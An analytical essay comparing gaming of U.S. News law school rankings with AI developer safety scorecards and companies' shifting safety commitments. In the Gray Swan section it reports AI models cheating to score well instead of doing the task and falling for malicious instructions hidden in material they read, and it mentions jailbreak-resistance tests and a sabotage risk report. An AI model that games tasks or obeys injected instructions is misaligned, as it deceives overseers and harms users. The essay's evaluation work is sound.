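On November 16, 2022, Yale Law School announced it would stop taking part in the ranking, which it had topped every year since 1990. Harvard followed within hours. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, wrote in *Why Yale Law School Is Leaving the U.S. News & World Report Rankings* (2022) that the school had invested in programmes that made it better but "perversely work to lower our scores".

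Gerken objected that the ranking discouraged schools from supporting public-interest careers, giving need-based aid, and admitting working-class students. Median test scores and grades made up a fifth of the score, and The Washington Times (2022) quotes her as saying that this pushed schools to overlook promising applicants who couldn't afford test preparation. Deans had made much the same complaints to Sauder and Espeland in the 2000s, but now they came from the top-ranked school. U.S. News replied that Yale had mischaracterised its ranking, according to The Independent's *Yale Law School pulls itself from ‘perverse’ university rankings*.

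IAALS's *Law Schools Pull Out of U.S. News Rankings* lists Berkeley, Georgetown, Columbia and Stanford among the next to leave. Counts of the schools that eventually withdrew range from about a dozen to more than 20. Above the Law's *With Law Schools Dropping Like Flies From Its Ranking* gives the share as 10% of law schools, which would be about 19 of the 188 then ranked.

Some critics suspected a less noble motive. *Before Pulling Out of Rankings, Yale Law School Took a Hit*, in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, pointed out that Yale's score in the survey of deans and professors had recently fallen and that its first place was in danger. Harvard had already slipped to fourth. This may have made leaving easier, but it doesn't affect whether the ranking discouraged need-based aid.

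### Why U.S. News could rank them anyway

In earlier years, schools that refused to cooperate ranked lower because U.S. News estimated their missing figures conservatively. But by 2022 the ABA required schools to publish most of the figures that the magazine needed. Derek Muller, a law professor at Notre Dame who forecasts the ranking, says in TaxProf Blog's *Projected 2026-27 U.S. News Law School Rankings* that he has about 75% of the information behind it once the ABA releases its annual data on admissions and faculty. The disclosure rules, which campaigners had won to protect applicants, therefore made it safer for a school to withdraw but also made withdrawal much less effective as a threat. In 2023, Yale was still ranked first, tied with Stanford.

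Schools could still withhold their spending figures and their responses to the reputation survey. U.S. News relied on schools for both, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors. A school gains little by refusing to fill in the survey, since other deans can still rate it. The spending figures were harder to replace, and U.S. News dropped them from the formula.

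The magazine announced this and other changes in a letter to deans on January 2, 2023, after talking to more than 100 law schools. Yale stayed out of the ranking. The dean of the University of New Hampshire's law school called the changes "too little, too late, and too vague", according to 2Civility.

For the first ranking under the new formula, U.S. News published a preview of the top 14 schools that turned out to be wrong, and postponed the full list by several weeks. Lat, in *The New U.S. News Rankings*, attributes this partly to substantial discrepancies between the magazine's data and the ABA's. Comparing the two sources before publication is a sensible check, much like the one the magazine ran on LSAT medians in 1995.

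For the 2026 ranking, the magazine asked 200 schools for data and 157 responded, according to Sui (2026). Some of the other 43 may have ignored the request for reasons other than protest. Refusing to provide data no longer keeps a school off the list.

### The old and new formulas

The boycott changed the formula. The table compares the weights in the last ranking before the overhaul, published in 2022, with those in the 2026 ranking. The older weights come from TaxProf Blog's *Methodology Changes In The New 2024 U.S. News Law School Rankings* (2023), and most of the newer ones from Above the Law (2026).

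| Indicator | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation among deans and professors | 25% | 12.5% |
| Reputation among lawyers and judges | 15% | 12.5% |
| Median LSAT or similar test score | 11.25% | 5% |
| Median undergraduate grades | 8.75% | 4% |
| Share of applicants accepted | 1% | 1% |
| Graduates' employment | 18% | 33% |
| Bar exam passes at the first attempt | 3% | 18% |
| Bar exam passes within two years | – | 7% |
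| Graduates' debt | 5% | – |
| Students per teacher and per librarian | 3% | 7% |
| Spending per student, including financial aid | 10% | – |

The new formula is closer to what the ranking's defenders had always said the ranking was for. Graduates' employment and bar exam results now make up 58% of the score, compared with 21% in 2022 and 20% in 2005. U.S. News also removed two indicators, spending and student debt, that schools could improve without helping students. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The US News T14 Is Dead* (2026) points out that schools didn't report spending to the ABA and could easily manipulate it. A school could lower its graduates' average debt by admitting richer students who didn't need to borrow.

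The median LSAT score matters much less in the magazine's ranking than it did. In 2022, it had four-fifths as much weight as employment ten months after graduation, and now it has less than a sixth as much.

### Can a school still select its way up?

A school can raise its bar exam pass rate by teaching better or by dismissing students who are likely to fail. In an invented example, 85 of a school's 100 students would pass. Before graduation, the school dismisses five of its weakest students, only one of whom would have passed. Its pass rate rises to 84 out of 95, or about 88%, without any student learning more law. Dismissal is sometimes the right decision, because it saves a student with little chance of becoming a lawyer another year or two of fees. As with a surgeon's decision not to operate, the published rate can't show whether a dismissal was justified.

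Transfer students have also become more valuable to law schools, because their new school gets the credit when they pass the bar exam, and bar results now count for 25% of the score, up from 3% in 2022. High-ranked schools therefore have more reason to recruit the best students from lower-ranked schools, which lose some of the students most likely to pass.

U.S. News adjusts for the difficulty of the bar exam by giving a school more points when its graduates pass in a state where fewer people pass. Muller says this helped Stanford, because California's pass rate is lower than that of New York, where Yale's graduates most often take the exam (Lat, in *Stanford Ends Yale’s Reign As The #1 Law School*). This is a little like the risk adjustment for heart surgery, but it corrects for the difficulty of the exam and not for the ability of the students.

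Some old tricks may now help a school's ranking more than they used to. Espeland and Sauder found schools timing professors' leave to improve their student-teacher ratio, which counted for 2% of the ranking in 2022 and now counts for 5%.

Even with better incentives, a national ranking of job results isn't useful to every applicant. *The Silly U.S. News Law School Rankings* (Tobin, 2024) describes a school that dominates its local job market and sends hardly any graduates elsewhere. The school deserves credit for getting its graduates jobs, but its high rank is of little use to an applicant who wants to work in another state.

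### Five graduates and fifty places

Yale lost its share of first place in 2026. Of its 215 graduates from 2024, 96.2% had full-time, long-term jobs or were in further study, compared with 98.4% of Stanford's 199. Yale would have matched Stanford's percentage if about five more of its graduates had found such jobs, or if it had paid for five fellowships.

Small differences matter even more further down the list. In TaxProf Blog's projection for the next ranking, the school ranked 50th for employment has about 94% of its graduates in positions that earn full credit, and the school ranked 100th has about 89%, a gap of about five graduates in a class of 100.

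U.S. News now averages the results of two graduating classes to reduce the effect of chance. Suppose each of a school's 100 graduates has a 90% chance of finding a job that earns full credit, independently of the others. Luck alone would typically move a single class's result about three percentage points above or below 90%. Averaging two classes cuts this to about two points, but a two-point difference can still move a school in the middle of the list 20 places on the employment indicator.

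A school's employment rank can still change a lot under two-year averaging. The University of South Dakota's average is projected to fall from 94.1% to 89.4%, which would take it from 48th to 102nd. Both averages include the class of 2024, so the fall comes entirely from replacing the class of 2023 with the class of 2025, whose rate must have been about nine points lower. Averaging halves the drop in the first year, but the class of 2025 will also count in the following year's ranking. Real improvements also take longer to count in full.

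### Did the ranking become less stable?

From 1990 to 2022, the same 14 schools held the top 14 places, with minor exceptions. The Volokh Conspiracy's analysis found that this group no longer held those places after the overhaul. Texas A&M had already climbed from 60th to 46th between 2020 and 2022, then rose to 29th in 2023 and 22nd by 2025. It now has the best employment figures in the country.

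Berkeley, by contrast, fell to 16th overall in 2026, although deans and professors rate it joint fifth, according to TaxProf Blog (2026). Its dean, Erwin Chemerinsky, blamed changes in the magazine's formula rather than any decline in the school, according to Realtid's *Yale petas från förstaplatsen*, a Swedish report that draws on Reuters. Eric Brooks, who directs education data analysis at U.S. News, said in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Law and GSB claim top spots in U.S. News rankings* (2026) that the weights hadn't changed that year and that schools had moved because their data had. Berkeley's latest fall did come from new data, but its reputation would have protected it much better under the old weights.

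Brooks defends the overhaul by arguing that outcomes matter more than whom a school admits, and that outcomes naturally vary more from year to year. He says the ranking has largely stabilised since the initial upheaval. The top of the list partly supports him, since the biggest rise among the top 20 schools in 2026 was five places (ABA Journal's *Stanford tops latest US News law school rankings*). But lower down, Nebraska, Wayne State and Richmond each climbed nine places to tie for 62nd, according to *2026–2027 US News Law School Rankings Are Out* by LSAT Demon, a test-preparation company.

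Muller's forecasts also suggest that small differences in the data can change ranks near the top. He expected Yale to fall to third in 2025, but it came joint first. He expected it to be about fifth in 2026, but it came joint second. He had warned in TaxProf Blog's *Could Yale Really Drop to #5* (2026) that slight errors in his employment estimates could change the result. Applicants shouldn't read much into a difference of three places, because an expert with most of the data can miss by that many.

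More movement in the ranking doesn't mean more gaming. A noisier ranking may even weaken the incentive to game, because a dean can't be sure that a small improvement will raise the school's rank. But it also weakens the incentive to teach better and exposes more schools to a sudden fall they did nothing to cause.

### Have admissions and scholarships changed?

There is little evidence so far on whether schools have changed whom they admit or how they award scholarships since 2023. In a January 2023 letter, U.S. News acknowledged the concern that the ranking encouraged schools to give scholarships for LSAT scores instead of financial need, but said this would take more time to address.

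Cutting the LSAT's weight by more than half should make these scholarships less attractive to schools. But the median still counts directly, and a student with a high score may also improve the school's bar exam and employment results. Daniel Rodriguez, a former law school dean at Northwestern, says in Tipping the Scales' *Future of Law Schools* that schools claimed to judge applicants on many criteria while paying close attention to their medians, and that he did the same. To test whether this has changed, researchers could compare scholarship offers to applicants just above and just below a school's median, before and after 2023. If schools have stopped using scholarships to raise their medians, the gap between the two groups' offers should have narrowed.

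## What do AI developer scorecards measure, and who supplies the evidence?

Law schools report most of their figures to an accreditor in a standard format. Organisations that grade AI companies on safety have no equivalent standardised data and rely mostly on what the companies choose to disclose.

The broadest of these scorecards is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute has published four editions since November 2024. The latest came out in July 2026 and was still listed as current on the institute's home page in early December.

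### From evidence to grades

Until June 3, 2026, the institute's staff collected evidence on each indicator from company documents, research papers, test results, news reports and a 35-question survey sent to the companies. They then arranged the evidence in grading sheets for seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

Each expert gives every company a letter grade in the domains he or she reviews. The sheets describe what the letters mean. In Risk Assessment, for example, an A requires comprehensive testing with independent review, and an F means there is no credible assessment. The experts decide how much weight to give each indicator.

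The institute turns the letters into numbers, from 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F, with about 0.3 more for a plus and 0.3 less for a minus. It averages the experts' grades in each domain and then averages the six domains:

| | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 (C+) |
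| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 (F) |

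Averaging lets a good grade make up for a bad one. The top three companies all did best in Information Sharing and worst in Existential Safety, which covers preparations for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. A reader who mainly wants to know whether Anthropic could control such a system will learn more from its D+ in Existential Safety than from its overall C+.

Because the experts choose their own weights, they can give the same company very different grades. Suppose a company deserves an A for its test results and an F for its record of incidents. An expert who gives the test results three-quarters of the weight would grade it B, and one who gives the incidents three-quarters would grade it D. One advantage is that a company can't calculate which indicator would raise its grade most, as a law school dean could with the U.S. News formula. But the institute keeps individual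 grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed. The index also has no equivalent of the confidence interval that New York prints beside each hospital's death rate.

A different panel might also grade differently. This one includes the president of a group that campaigns for AI regulation and a professor who started a well-known public statement on AI risk. They may well be right about the risks, but experts who worry less about them would probably grade Existential Safety more leniently.

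### What do the 37 indicators look at?

The indicators fall into five groups by their main type of evidence. The counts are approximate because some indicators use several types.

| Main evidence | Indicators | Examples | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company documents and accounts of its practices | 24 | Safety frameworks, tests for dangerous capabilities, whistleblowing policies | The company |
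| Pledges and voluntary schemes | 4 | Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | The company |
| Answering the index's own survey | 1 | | The company |
| Benchmark results | 4 | Stanford's HELM Safety test | Outside researchers choose the tests, and the company builds the model |
| Incidents and conduct | 4 | Lawsuits over deaths, military work, treatment of whistleblowers, lobbying | Partly the company, but also journalists, courts and employees |

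About 29 of the 37 indicators depend mainly on what a company writes or chooses to sign. These can still be useful. A safety framework, a company's published policy on dangerous AI capabilities, for example, gives outsiders something to hold the company to. But the company can rewrite it, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the largest companies have weakened key commitments.

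Even the indicators about real work usually depend on the company's description of it. In Risk Assessment, the institute checks which tests a company has run, but it relies mostly on model cards, the documents that companies publish about their own models and tests.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, give the company less control. It can't keep a bad result out of the index, although it may be able to train a model to do well on the test. The incident indicators can also include facts that a company would rather hide. For example, Meta enforced an agreement that barred criticism of the company, and the experts counted this against its whistleblowing record.

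### What does silence mean?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, while Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Answering is itself an indicator, and the answers also supply evidence for other indicators, such as unpublished whistleblowing policies.

An honest answer can make a company look bad. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside safety tests before releasing its model. The institute found no public mention of such tests at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral, and all four companies got an F in Risk Assessment. Z.ai's candour doesn't seem to have lowered its grade, but only because F is the lowest grade.

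Mistral came last and said the index's framework didn't suit its approach to developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, which makes it hard to do well on indicators such as stopping users from removing safeguards. That indicator might be unfair to Mistral, or it might reflect a real danger of releasing models this way. The objection doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework or whistleblowing policy, since neither depends on how a company releases its models.

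Chinese companies have a somewhat better excuse for publishing little. The Future of Life Institute notes that they may make fewer voluntary commitments than American companies because they take guidance from draft laws and government standards instead, and it gave the experts a summary of the Chinese rules for each domain. But China has no binding national rules that explicitly cover the most extreme AI risks, so if a Chinese company publishes no tests for those risks, readers can't assume it ran such tests for the regulator.

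The experts disagreed about how to interpret the lack of reported retaliation against whistleblowers at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some thought it left little to evaluate, while others noted it as a point about the companies' records. It could mean that employees are free to speak, or that they are too frightened to. Law schools had a similar problem with graduates who didn't reply, but a school could phone them.

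### Who checks what the companies say?

The institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. It also struggles to distinguish a company that does little about safety from one that does a lot but discloses little.

The index leaves out some important practices. For example, it doesn't grade how much a company spends on preventing the theft of its models, because companies rarely disclose it. The institute also warns that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document. A company's published policies won't show whether an engineer who finds a problem the night before a launch would feel able to delay it.

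One indicator measures whether independent experts have reviewed a company's own tests for dangerous capabilities. The grading sheet lists "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. Several companies let outsiders run their own tests before a model is released, but keep a good deal of control over the results. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have the final say over what their own model reports include about these tests. Outsiders who test an OpenAI model before its release need the company's approval to publish the results, but can freely publish tests they run afterwards.

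Auditors can check a hospital's data against patients' charts, and a law school's LSAT scores against the test organisation's records. The institute has no comparable records for most of its indicators. This doesn't show that AI companies are lying, but if one were, the institute would probably not find out unless an employee or a journalist found out first.

Audits may help. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year and show the auditor unredacted versions of what they publish under the law. The auditor will check whether the company has met its obligations under the law, including those concerning its safety framework. That should expose some false claims, but a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

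### How much can a small change matter?

OpenAI scored 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and got a C+. In the next edition, in 2026, it scored 2.28 and got a C. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed the same.

Judging from the published tables, a company appears to get a letter grade only when its score reaches that grade's number, with no rounding up. A C+ corresponds to 2.3, so a score of 2.31 received one and 2.28 didn't. In the previous edition, 1.02 was a D and 0.98 was a D-. However, the 2026 report is inconsistent, since one sentence gives OpenAI a C+.

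A single expert could have kept OpenAI's grade at C+. If all seven experts graded a domain and one had given OpenAI a B instead of a C, the domain average would have risen by a seventh of a point, or 0.14. The overall score would have risen by a sixth of that, or 0.024, to about 2.30. Not every expert grades every domain, and the effect would be larger with fewer experts.

At the bottom of the table, xAI scored 0.65, and a D- seems to begin at 0.7. If xAI rose from 0 to 0.7 in one domain, its overall score would rise by 0.7 ÷ 6, or about 0.12, to 0.77. It would no longer have a failing grade, even if nothing changed in the other five domains. (The gain could be smaller than this, because an F can stand for any average below 0.7. But xAI needs only 0.3 more points in one domain to pass.)

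The 2026 panel had a new member, and the institute added two indicators to Current Harms, on major safety incidents and military use. Either change could explain the 0.03 fall in OpenAI's score between editions, even if OpenAI did nothing differently. But the gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and xAI's 0.65 is far too large to depend on one expert or one indicator. The index separates the leading companies from the weakest much more reliably than it ranks neighbours such as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart.

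### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI, a nonprofit research group, rates only companies' safety frameworks. It assessed twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria, which it adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

Fixed weights make the scores more consistent than the index's, but they also make it easier for a company to work out what to write. A good written framework also doesn't prove that a company follows it. Google DeepMind scored 20% in SaferAI's 2025 ratings, where Anthropic came first with 35%. SaferAI's founder explained that Google DeepMind did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies.

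AI Lab Watch covers a wider range of what companies do to avert catastrophic risks from AI, including the safety research they publish. It is a project by one person, Zach Stein-Perlman. By July 2026 he hadn't updated it since September 2025, so it left out ten months of changes in the industry.

The three scorecards also share evidence. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its underlying evidence for the Safety Frameworks domain, though its own experts do the grading. It also uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. High ratings from all three are therefore weaker confirmation than high ratings from three separate investigations would be.

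### Scorecards that run their own tests

Two newer scorecards depend less on what companies say. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with one that Artificial Analysis developed, which checks whether a model still refuses when users try common tricks to get around its safeguards.

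The other comes from Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, and covers 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, one benchmark measures how often a model cheats to get a good score instead of doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading, so a single grade for Google would obscure these differences.

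Gray Swan says it funds its own public tests and controls the findings. It also develops benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests, which is a possible conflict of interest. The partnership doesn't seem to have improved Nvidia's results much, since one of Nvidia's models was the most vulnerable to hidden instructions.

These tests produce evidence that a company can't withhold, and they can keep up with new models. The institute's July grades covered GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, while Gray Swan's tracker already includes GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. But testing a model reveals little about how its developer treats whistleblowers or whether managers would delay a dangerous release.

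### Why not count the harm?

New York's heart surgery report cards count deaths, which hospitals can't easily dispute, although they can dispute how sick a patient was. SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the index mostly grade AI developers' precautions instead.

Scorecards can't easily judge the worst risks by outcomes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful AI company has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a reckless one has a 1% chance. After ten years, the careful company has about a 99% chance of a clean record, and the reckless one still has about a 90% chance. A scorecard that counted catastrophes would probably not distinguish the two companies until it was too late to prevent one.

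Lesser harms happen often enough to count. The experts considered lawsuits over suicides that families linked to chatbots, and reports that xAI's Grok had produced sexual images of children. But the incident indicator doesn't adjust for the number of users. A company with 500 million users will probably face more lawsuits than one with 5 million, even if its product is safer per user. To compare them fairly, the institute would need to know how many people use each product and, ideally, how vulnerable those people are, which would be a kind of risk adjustment. The allegations in lawsuits may also turn out to be false.

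Grading precautions makes sense if the graders know which precautions work, but experts disagree about that. For instance, many AI researchers study the inner workings of their models, hoping to spot dangerous behaviour, but one of the institute's experts objected that "detection is not prevention". If two surgeons disagreed about a technique, researchers could compare how many of their patients died, but grades for precautions don't allow that kind of comparison.

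## Could AI developers raise their grades without reducing risk, and do they?

An AI company could earn a better safety grade by making its models less dangerous, but it could also do so without reducing risk, by writing better documents, choosing easier tests or signing more pledges. There is evidence that AI companies use some of the same tactics as hospitals and law schools, but most of it concerns targets the companies set for themselves or rankings of their models' capabilities, rather than the safety scorecards.

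### Choosing which tests to run

A surgeon can protect her record by refusing a risky patient. The closest equivalent for an AI company is to skip a test that might show its model to be dangerous. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies in its 2026 index had run a human uplift trial on the model the index graded. These trials measure how much better people do at a dangerous task, such as the early steps of making a biological weapon, when they have the AI's help. xAI also reported nothing on whether its model could speed up AI research, and Meta didn't test for manipulation.

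These gaps don't prove that the companies were avoiding bad news, because uplift trials are slow and hard to interpret. In a post explaining changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had supported a large laboratory trial on biological risks. The results remained ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

The index gives companies little reason to skip a test. Its Risk Assessment grade depends on how thoroughly a company tests its models, so a company that finds and reports a dangerous ability should do better than one that never tested for it. A company's own safety framework can give it a stronger reason to skip a test, because the framework may require expensive safeguards once a test shows that a model has reached a danger threshold.

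A company can also run a test badly, which outsiders would find harder to spot. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of its attempts, testers who allow one attempt will report a 10% success rate. Testers who allow ten and count any success will report about 65%, which is closer to what a determined criminal could achieve. After its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques of this kind, though it thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models. It deserves some credit for admitting a fault that few outsiders could have discovered.

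A grade based on tests of a released model would miss any danger during the company's internal use before release. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after "some period of broad internal use".

### Submitting the best of many versions

The clearest evidence of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by how much people like their answers. Anyone can submit a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, much as chess federations rate players.

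*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most.

Luck alone makes testing several versions worthwhile. If a company submits ten copies of the same model, and chance typically moves each copy's score by 10 points, the best copy will score about 15 points too high on average. The company gains more if the versions also differ in quality. In the researchers' simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a 100-point lead means users prefer a model's answers about 64% of the time. The researchers then submitted several versions to the real site and found an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly identical.

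Some of the gain may be real, since a company that releases the most popular of its ten versions gives users a model they like better. But a rival that can enter only one version doesn't get the same chance, and readers never see the nine discarded scores.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) highlights another finding from the study, that the site showed users closed models more often than open ones and removed fewer of them. Developers of closed models therefore collected more data on what the site's voters like. The paper concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find a model's answers.

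The Arena doesn't measure safety, and gaming it doesn't raise a company's safety grade, though the Future of Life Institute did use the Arena's rankings to help decide which companies to grade. The study shows that some AI companies will select their best results when a public score matters to them and the rules allow it. They could do the same with any safety benchmark that accepted private entries.

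### Moving the danger threshold

Police forces once made crime appear to fall by downgrading offences. An AI company could likewise make its models look less dangerous by redefining what counts as dangerous. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a well-documented example of a changing definition, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a public log of changes:

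| Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A model that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. A second, higher threshold covered dramatic acceleration of AI progress. |
| February 2026 | Only a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one |
| April 2026 | The same, but Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
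| July 2026 | The same, but not if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI |

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, the company abandoned that threshold. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, points out that the company no longer commits to making such a case.

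Under the July change, AI tools could double the rate of AI progress without crossing the threshold if progress would otherwise have slowed to half its usual speed, because the tools would only bring it back to normal. Anthropic reasonably argues that the threshold is meant to catch a runaway acceleration, whereas a steady trend is a reason to expect more of the same. But Anthropic must let outsiders review its risk reports only if two conditions are met, and crossing the threshold is one of them, so the definition also affects how much scrutiny the company gets.

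Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the same month it began applying this stricter set of safeguards to some of its models. The standard no longer required it to protect those models from theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risks that ASL-3 addressed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, adds that stopping such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available (Karnofsky, 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Both reasons may be true, but the second concerns what the company could manage rather than how much protection was needed.

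There is also evidence that Anthropic doesn't simply move its thresholds to suit itself. It switched on the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, although it couldn't show that its models had reached the relevant threshold. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 while maintaining that the policy didn't require one. It also published a list of its changes, which a company trying to hide them wouldn't do.

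### The pledge to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The 2023 version, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026.

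Anthropic gave three reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so the company often couldn't show either that a model was dangerous or that it was safe. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. The research organisation RAND had described its highest level of security, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

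A collective action problem underlies all three. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if careful companies pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the safeguards expected under the old policy ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. He didn't think Anthropic should do either on its own.

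Williams and Freund explain that the old pledge also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause. Dropping the pledge weakens that incentive, much as New York weakened an incentive to game its report cards when it stopped counting some patients in cardiogenic shock. But dropping the pledge also removed some protection.

Anthropic now commits to delay its most capable models either when it has a clear lead over its competitors or when every competitor that has built such a model, or soon will, has strong safety measures. In the second case, Anthropic must at least match those measures. The second condition is hard to meet, because a single competitor without strong safety measures releases Anthropic from that commitment. If there were four such competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard (an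 invented figure), all four would meet it only about 41% of the time. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing but doesn't promise to.

Some people felt betrayed. In a reply to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what.

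The pledge had always been weaker than it sounded. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second let it do so if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They fault Anthropic for leaving readers with the impression that the commitment was binding, but think honesty about its limits is better than a pledge it wouldn't keep. They also note that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place.

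Other companies have weakened their commitments too. The Future of Life Institute's experts found that OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements based on what competitors do, that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had also backslid. If every company may relax its commitments when its rivals do, one company's decision to do so can justify the next. But if they all kept strict pledges and one newcomer made none, they would also face the competitive problem that Anthropic describes.

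None of this was an attempt to raise a grade. The experts criticised all four companies for it and urged Anthropic to reverse its decision. Worryingly, what the companies did seems to have had little effect on their grades. Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+, and its B- for Safety Frameworks was still the highest of the nine.

### Better documents and higher benchmark scores

Law schools moved money into brochures and scholarships because the ranking rewarded that spending. An AI company could similarly shift effort from work that graders can't see to the documents they read.

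Suppose a company gets an F in all six domains of the Future of Life Institute's index, then hires good writers to produce a safety framework, a whistleblowing policy and a full set of survey answers. If these earn it a C in each of Safety Frameworks, Governance and Information Sharing, its overall score rises from 0 to (3 × 2.0) ÷ 6 = 1.0, which is a D, even though its models might be exactly as dangerous as before.

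Some AI developers have raised their scores slightly through commitments that may not reduce risk. Four companies had no published safety framework, but the institute reports that signing general safety commitments raised their scores for Safety Frameworks. One expert dismissed these commitments as generic. Two of the four companies still got an F, and the other two got a D-, in part for having dedicated safety teams.

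Experts can also tell when a company's practices differ from its documents, but only if an employee or journalist has exposed those practices. They found that the treatment of whistleblowers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud didn't match the written policy.

Karnofsky gives a rare first-hand account of a target diverting effort from other work. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic concentrated on a handful of measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its network, which make it harder to steal a file as large as an AI model. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. Anthropic set this target itself, so his account isn't evidence about scorecards, but an outside grade based on a list of named measures could have the same effect.

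Benchmark scores can mislead in a different way. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general ability across dozens of models. Many safety scores rose with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A company could improve its safety score by building a bigger model and present this as progress on safety. The model may be better at avoiding certain mistakes, but it may also be better at helping someone build a weapon.

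The study is from 2024, and its finding applies to some tests more than others. Gray Swan's results for Google's models were very uneven, but if every safety test simply tracked general ability, the same models would do well on all of them. The institute now treats benchmark scores as a minimum. One of its experts equated passing them with "basic functionality", and others noted that companies with strong scores still had products linked to serious harm.

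Outright misreporting is the hardest tactic to assess. The institute doesn't accuse any company of giving it false figures, but it can't check the figures, so the lack of accusations is only weak evidence of honesty.

### Has a scorecard changed what a company does?

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios in 2026 that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at AI companies, and that rising participation showed they cared. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that he also cited Google's greater openness about its whistleblowing policy as an improvement.

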